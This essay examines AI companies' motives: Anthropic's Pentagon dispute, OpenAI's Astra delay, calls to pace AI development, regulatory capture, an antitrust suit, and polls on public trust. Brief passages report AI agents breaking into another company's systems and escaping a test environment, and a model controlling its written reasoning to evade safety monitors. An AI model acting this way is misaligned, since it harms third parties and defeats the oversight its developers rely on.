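That fall the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

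In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei refused to let the department use Anthropic's AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, because he thought today's AI wasn't reliable enough for them. He thought they might one day be vital to national defense and offered to help improve their reliability. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled out such surveillance.

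OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a deal on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Under his January order, any company that signed a new contract had to accept lawful use as the limit. OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon too, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei was plainly angry with OpenAI, but rivalry can't easily explain his refusal, because he announced it a day before the deal.

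### The ban and the lawsuits

Also on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

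Anthropic won in California. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She doubted that officials had ever feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had called Anthropic a hostile party in a memo of 2 March, but two days later he wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

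Anthropic lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

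Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts. Lin's ruling, still in force at that point, protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and its unrelated business with military contractors.

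### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon agreement itself was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of the roughly $4.7 billion in revenue that the company's later growth figures imply for the first quarter of 2026. A good reputation could easily be worth more than that.

Hegseth's threat was much more serious. Before Amodei refused, Hegseth told him he would stop anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic. Taken literally, that included Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic later told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its leaders may have expected a judge to block the most extreme measures, as Lin did within four weeks. But even a 20% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, five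 times the most Anthropic could have earned from the agreement.

The loss is uncertain. According to evidence filed with the US District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions.

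Anthropic's public statements about the damage varied with the audience. On 5 March Amodei told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected, while in court the company stressed how much it could lose. The claims are compatible because Amodei was describing the Pentagon's formal letter, which was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In April the Washington court called the financial risk "relatively contained". Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the company was in no danger of collapse.

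The refusal also brought Anthropic unusual allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed arguments on its side in Washington. But the company had also made enemies of the president and the defense secretary a few months before it planned to sell shares.

Michael himself accused Anthropic of advertising, writing in his memo that the company was using the talks for "Anthropic's own public relations". The private emails are the best evidence against this. He and Amodei had been discussing these restrictions since December, before the newspapers covered the dispute, and Amodei made much the same argument in private as he later made in public. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If Anthropic had mainly wanted a public fight, it would have had little reason to spend three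 months exchanging draft contract language.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting power, specifically a veto over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to phone them whenever it wanted an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that the company sought any control beyond its usage policy, and its offer to step aside also counts against the accusation. Still, a company that sets rules for an army has some power over it, whatever its reasons. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders weren't acting only for money and fairly good evidence that they weren't just advertising, but it doesn't show how much they wanted a say in how governments use AI.

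In his February statement, Amodei also said Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, this was a bigger sacrifice than the Pentagon agreement. But the cutoff also supported Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on chip exports, and Amodei cited it as proof of the company's loyalty to the United States. Anthropic had reasons of both principle and political advantage to act, so we can't tell from this case which one motivated it.

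### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing down one of its models because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

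OpenAI had also just had an accident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. The reinforcement learning run resumed on 28 August.

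Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay. A competitor was unlikely to catch up in under four weeks unless it was already close behind. By the release, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it said that only a small group of testers would get the strongest hacking functions at first. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, a drawback that would last longer than the delay.

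The safeguards OpenAI tested before releasing Astra were considerably better than its previous ones. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But in *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. The company released Astra anyway, noting that the model broke safety restrictions less often in its tests.

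A company interested only in profit would probably have done much the same. OpenAI had published its framework in 2023, and ignoring it just after an accident would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. The Trump administration was also working out how to evaluate models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. The Astra case doesn't show whether OpenAI acted on principle or out of self-interest, but the company behaved better than in May 2024, when its staff had about a week to test GPT-4o.

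### Mythos and caution at other companies

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would use Mythos, its strongest model for hacking, in defensive security work with selected partners. Other customers waited eight to twelve weeks, until Anthropic released a safer version in June that its head of product management described to Axios as "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI didn't give one of its models a Critical rating until 1 September. This is weak evidence that it had nothing equivalent to sell in the meantime, though the two companies' ratings are not directly comparable.

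During those weeks Anthropic gave up some sales of its best model and helped national security agencies for free. But it was short of computing power, so it may not have been able to serve many more customers. It also regained some of the political standing it had lost over the Pentagon's terms. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House, and the press soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos. Limiting access to a dangerous model was a sensible precaution, but it was too useful to Anthropic to count as much of a sacrifice.

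Google kept a chatbot back for longer than Anthropic did. It demonstrated its LaMDA model in May 2021 but only began opening a chatbot to the general public in March 2023, under competitive pressure from ChatGPT. Its AI chief, Jeff Dean, openly gave staff a commercial reason for caution in December 2022, saying that Google had to be more careful than a small startup because wrong answers would damage its reputation.

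In June 2023 Meta declined to release Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, because people might misuse it. Meta wasn't selling a product based on Voicebox, so it gave up little revenue. Still, Meta had no founding promise about AI, and it made the kind of decision that its rivals present as evidence of their ideals. xAI restricted Grok's image tool in January 2026, but only after users had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures and the public had objected, so that decision doesn't show what Musk would give up without pressure.

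## Are the companies' warnings about AI a business strategy?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four competing AI companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him the same day. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics began looking for a commercial motive almost immediately.

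### What each leader proposed

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

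Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access its own employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, it offered the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support. In the third, democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reach critical capability levels.

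In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a way for developers and governments to slow down or pause AI development together, Quartz reported. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests for AI's most dangerous abilities the same month. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy.

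Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reported that Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might slow down and that he hoped to coordinate with other laboratories. After Amodei's essay, he promised to give evaluators the same access. He soon went further than Amodei in one respect, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from antitrust rules. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that the change would have downsides but thought it worthwhile.

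Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). His post didn't commit xAI to anything.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable.

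### What slowing down would cost

Embedded evaluators are cheap for a company worth over a trillion dollars. They might embarrass the company, but they can't make it stop. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which evaluators invited in by a company can't do.

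A speed limit would cost Anthropic much more. The company would still owe payments on its computing contracts, and investors bought its shares expecting fast growth. But it would also save some money on training, and its competitors would be slowing down too. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to design an agreement, but his support for one shows much less willingness to sacrifice than slowing down alone would.

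The effect on the other companies depends on the kind of limit. If it applies only above a certain level of capability, xAI and Meta can catch up while the leaders wait. If every company must improve at the same limited rate, they stay in their current order, with Anthropic arguably in front. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing its share offering when Amodei called for restraint.

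Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the offering. The essay did put money at risk, because if talk of slowing down had cut the share price by a tenth, the company would have received about $9 billion less in November. But a successful offering makes it harder to slow down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes the pressure to justify such valuations with better and better models.

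OpenAI has already accepted some delay. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, a month after its first pause, because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Although OpenAI had commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem after two such accidents, it did stop training.

### Hype, distraction and capture

The cynical explanations of the warnings are often lumped together, although they predict different behavior.

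One theory holds that the warnings help sell the product, since a model powerful enough to end civilisation should also be able to do routine office work. The blogger Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "It is called 'existential risk.'" If he were right, Anthropic should have stressed the danger most to prospective investors, but Mowshowitz found that it played down the danger in its prospectus. This is more telling because prospectuses usually list every risk the lawyers can think of. Hype explains claims about how powerful a particular model is better than it explains a request that the government slow every company down.

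Another explanation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are happening now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, made this argument in March 2023 against the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted people to focus on exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. Their worry is reasonable, but the evidence on public attention doesn't support it. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Distraction could still be a problem among legislators, who have less time than survey participants.

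The most popular explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for instance to keep out smaller competitors. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Neither man was neutral, since Meta was publishing its models' weights and feared rules against doing so, and Sacks was an investor in technology companies who wanted fewer state laws.

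In 2026, more commentators accused AI companies of using warnings about AI to serve their business interests. The conservative editor Mollie Hemingway said that the people raising the alarm want to "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance, 2026, in *Mollie Hemingway*). The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American air routes and never let in a new major airline in forty years. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "regulatory capture" is too kind a term, because big business doesn't need to capture rules it created. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

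It would be odd for one company to use the same warnings both to distract legislators and to capture a regulator, because distraction is meant to avoid the regulation that capture depends on. Different companies could still be pursuing different strategies.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all three explanations "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

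The first is that independent experts are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also cites people who gave up valuable shares to leave AI companies and warn the public.

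Alexander gives this evidence a little too much weight, because Hinton had worked at Google for a decade, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. The evidence still refutes the idea that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show why a particular executive talks about it. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this difficulty in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition. Knowing that the Baptists are sincere doesn't help us judge the bootleggers' motives, and an AI executive could have either kind of motive or both.

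Alexander's second reason applies to the executives themselves, who voiced these fears before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he wasn't working in technology, Amodei took part in a debate on how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would slip, and that he hoped to get the competing organisations to cooperate. His 2026 plan is recognisably the same idea. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

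This is very good evidence against the theory that the fear is an act. But people acquire interests after they form beliefs, and those interests can affect how they act on the beliefs. Altman's fear led him within months to propose building AI before Google did. Amodei now holds that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment, but that it makes sense in 2026. His reason is plausible, but the change also suits his company, which was behind in 2023 and is now ahead.

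Self-interest could have explained the opposite sequence just as easily. In 2023 a pause would have held back OpenAI and given Anthropic time to catch up, so a purely selfish Amodei should have favored one. His actual choice is therefore only weak evidence that he acted out of self-interest.

The third reason is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". Few industries have tried to win customers by telling them the product may kill everyone, and a company that says so invites bans, lawsuits and protests. Amodei's warnings didn't persuade the president, who answered the September proposals by writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as Mills reports.

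I think this argument is weaker on its own than the other two, because companies sometimes pursue bad strategies, and a strategy that harms the industry may still help one company in it.

Anthropic's share offering also went very well two months after the essay, so warning about AI can't have been very bad for business.

### What a captured regulator would look like

The standard theory, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, is that an industry seeks regulation because the government can do things for it that the market won't, such as keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board did this for the airlines. The economist Alex Tabarrok compared AI with the airlines in a September 2026 post on what regulatory capture looks like. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees with him that the standard theory doesn't apply to AI companies.

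The companies' record mostly counts against the theory that they warn about AI to win rules that shut out competitors. The closest they came to seeking such rules was in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license the most capable models. The following month, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He had dropped the licensing idea just as OpenAI's competitors were becoming a serious threat, which makes it less likely that he proposed it to shut them out.

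California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, also doesn't fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and spare small companies. Suspicion of capture is more reasonable for rules that affect models with published weights. Users can strip the safeguards from these models, so a strict rule on safeguards could make them very hard to release legally. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, would then lose some cheap competitors.

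Cowen prefers a different explanation. After reading Roose's book on the feuds between the leaders, he concluded that each sincerely believes the world would be best off if his own company won. So he thinks people should believe them when they say their motives are altruistic, even though their selfish motives point the same way. In his view, they are sincerely worried about safety but even more worried about losing, because they already have plenty of money and want to be able to achieve things before the others do.

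This explains why a leader would support a slowdown only if it preserved his lead. It fits Amodei and Musk better than Hassabis. It is hard to refute because selfish and unselfish reasons for wanting to win usually lead to the same choices.

Cowen suggests watching the companies' spending on computing, which was still rising while their leaders talked about restraint. This spending is useful evidence of how far the leaders expect to slow down, but it can't prove they are insincere, because Amodei never proposed to stop training, and safety research and serving customers also require computing power. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, which none of the four leaders offered to do.

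### Where the political money went

Political spending is better evidence of what AI companies want than their essays are, because a company that privately dislikes a rule can pay to defeat it. The industry's largest political fund has mostly opposed the kind of state law that the companies would be expected to support if they were using warnings about AI to get regulation that benefits them.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who with his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025. It wants a single national framework in place of state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety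 bill. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set up its own super PACs and planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the other side, had raised about six times that amount. Anthropic could easily afford the gift, which it announced on the same day as a $30 billion investment in the company. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million.

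Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he is the company's president, and his donation contrasts awkwardly with Altman's position. In September, Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI". Leading the Future also wants a federal framework, but that phrase can describe either a strict national law or a weak one that mainly cancels state laws. The super PAC's choice of targets suggests that its donors would accept the weak one.

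The companies' positions on particular bills are just as mixed. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic first asked legislators to let the state act only after harm had occurred. After they weakened the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later, but that law largely requires what Anthropic was already doing.

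Most of the money has gone toward having fewer state laws, which is ordinary lobbying. Anthropic is the exception, and its spending fits either sincere concern or a wish to make competitors meet standards that it already meets. Amodei's proposed speed limit would test these explanations better than SB 53 did, because it might constrain Anthropic before anyone else, given how much METR thinks the company's progress has sped up. If Anthropic spends heavily to pass such a law without writing itself an exemption, it will be much harder to argue that it supports regulation to gain an advantage over competitors.

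### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They argue that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As earlier evidence, they cite the July statement in which employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

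The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress or the White House for rules, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They say it is illegal for competitors to agree among themselves.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is showing that the companies had an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than parallel behavior by competitors, and the statement "Dario is right" is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is more specific, but giving evaluators access doesn't by itself slow AI development.

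If the companies did agree to limit their progress, the agreement might be illegal even if they meant to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the justices held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Agreements to hold back a technology can also harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

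Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the American government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks without legal risk. He thought officials didn't need to take part. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao reject the idea, calling the request "a ruse", and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

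The experts' answer fits Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin without an exemption. It helps less with Amodei's second step, in which companies would set common limits on their progress, because that step is the most likely to break the law. An American waiver also wouldn't cover Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out. Guidance from an American regulator covers only what the government itself won't challenge, so subscribers could still sue.

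## How far does the public distrust AI companies and their leaders?

When four company leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026, few Americans were inclined to trust them. In surveys from the past year or so, the share who rated AI companies or their leaders positively ranges from 5% to 38%, largely because pollsters asked about different things and treated people with no opinion differently.

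### Opinions of the technology

Americans are wary of AI itself. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that recruited people at random, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In one, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

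Offering a middle answer makes a big difference to how many people seem optimistic about AI. Gallup and Bentley University let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% chose that answer, 39% said AI does more harm, and 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac University asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered no middle answer. Its report *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The questions' different subjects may also explain part of the gap between 9% and 34%.

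Headlines can add to the confusion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, puts the heading "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI" over a question about how much people trust it. That figure combines the 36% who said they trusted AI "not at all" with the 27% who said they trusted it a little.

People can also rely on AI and dislike those who lead its development. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 26% of Gen Z adults thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers. But 52% of Gen Z adults said that the people leading AI development don't represent their interests, compared with 43% of boomers.

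### AI companies as a group

The largest survey on the subject comes from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), which had YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The other 85% includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know", so it is not the share who distrust the companies.

These are the main American surveys that asked about AI companies, or about businesses in general:

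| Survey | Paid for by | Dates | Sample | What it asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 1 Nov–11 Dec 2025 | 51,993, online | Whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust AI companies |
| Quinnipiac University | The university | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397, by phone | Whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent "your interests" | 5% yes, 47% no, 46% don't know enough |
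| Laughlin | Morning Consult | 6 May 2026 | 1,048 | Who can be trusted to use AI responsibly | AI companies: 14 points more "cannot" than "can" |
| Gallup | Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270, online | "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | 27% "a lot" or "some" |

Gallup's question is about businesses of every kind, including banks that use chatbots as well as AI companies like OpenAI. It also leaves almost nobody undecided. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses to use AI responsibly and 79% didn't.

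Quinnipiac, by contrast, told people they could say they didn't know enough, and nearly half did. Of those who picked a side, nine in ten said AI's leaders did not represent their interests. That isn't quite the same as distrust, since a customer can think a company is honest and still believe it works for its shareholders.

In Quinnipiac's tables, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to feel unrepresented than those who said they knew hardly anything. In the first group, 64% felt unrepresented and only 9% felt represented. In the second, 29% felt unrepresented and 69% didn't know enough to answer. Self-ratings are a poor measure of actual knowledge, but the results don't suggest that ignorance is the main source of the hostility.

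### Ratings of individual companies

Americans rate AI brands more favorably than "AI companies". Morning Consult asks people every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing, and lets them answer "don't know". The first three columns below give its results for all adults in March and April 2026. The last column comes from *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026), for which Alvarez, Clark and Halsey asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of.

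| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | Voters who have heard of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 96% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | at least 92% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 47% |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | 15% |

More people trusted than distrusted each brand in the table except xAI, although the same polling company found that Americans on balance didn't trust AI companies to use AI responsibly. The two questions differ, but I suspect people also think of news stories about layoffs and data centers when they hear "AI companies", and of a product that helped them write an email when they hear "Gemini".

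Morning Consult found that 17% of Americans trusted Anthropic, nearly twice the share who distrusted it. That figure is low mainly because most Americans had no opinion, so it is not equivalent to the 15% trust in AI companies that Anthropic's survey found.

Recognition also explains much of the difference between trust surveys and reputation rankings. Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in America. Harris asks people to rate only companies they are familiar with, so a small and perhaps friendly group rates the little-known ones. The reputation consultancy Caliber noticed the same pattern in *Few People Trust AI*, where the little-known AI company Cohere scored highest, at 81 out of 100, and Meta, which almost everyone knows, scored lowest, at 61.

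The people who have heard of Anthropic are also unrepresentative of the public. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of the company was 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who stopped at high school. Anthropic's good ranking may not last as more people hear of the company.

Alvarez and colleagues also included an invented company, Moros, in their list. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it, so few people were ticking boxes at random.

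### What young adults think of the leaders

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab published a poll that asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Respondents chose "trust" or "don't trust" for each of nine technology executives, according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026). The trust figures come from TechSpot, except for Huang's, which is inferred from the roughly 70% distrust reported in TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

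| Executive | Company | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX and xAI | 30% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | about 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

Press reports of the poll disagree on how many people distrusted Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts it at about 75%, but Wilkins' article gives 69%, which fits the 31% who trusted him.

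Amodei did worst of the frontier developers' leaders, which led to headlines such as The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The result is odd because Anthropic came 15th in a reputation ranking that year, and odder still because he did worse than Musk, whom nearly half the country dislikes.

### How a forced choice turns strangers into villains

An April 2026 survey by the polling company Verasight helps explain this. It asked 2,000 adults how favorable or unfavorable their opinion of each executive was, and let them answer "neither" or say they weren't familiar with the person. Half said they weren't familiar with Amodei, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

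If 1,000 adults answered as Verasight's respondents did, about 125 would like Amodei, 133 would dislike him, 240 would have no view either way, and 502 wouldn't know who he is. CNBC's question allows only "trust" or "don't trust". If the same adults answered it, those who like him would say "trust" and those who dislike him would say "don't trust". The other 742 would also have to choose, and most people asked whether they trust a stranger with a dangerous technology will say no. If one in six of them chose "trust", that would add 124 people to the "trust" side and 618 to the other, for totals of 249 and 751.

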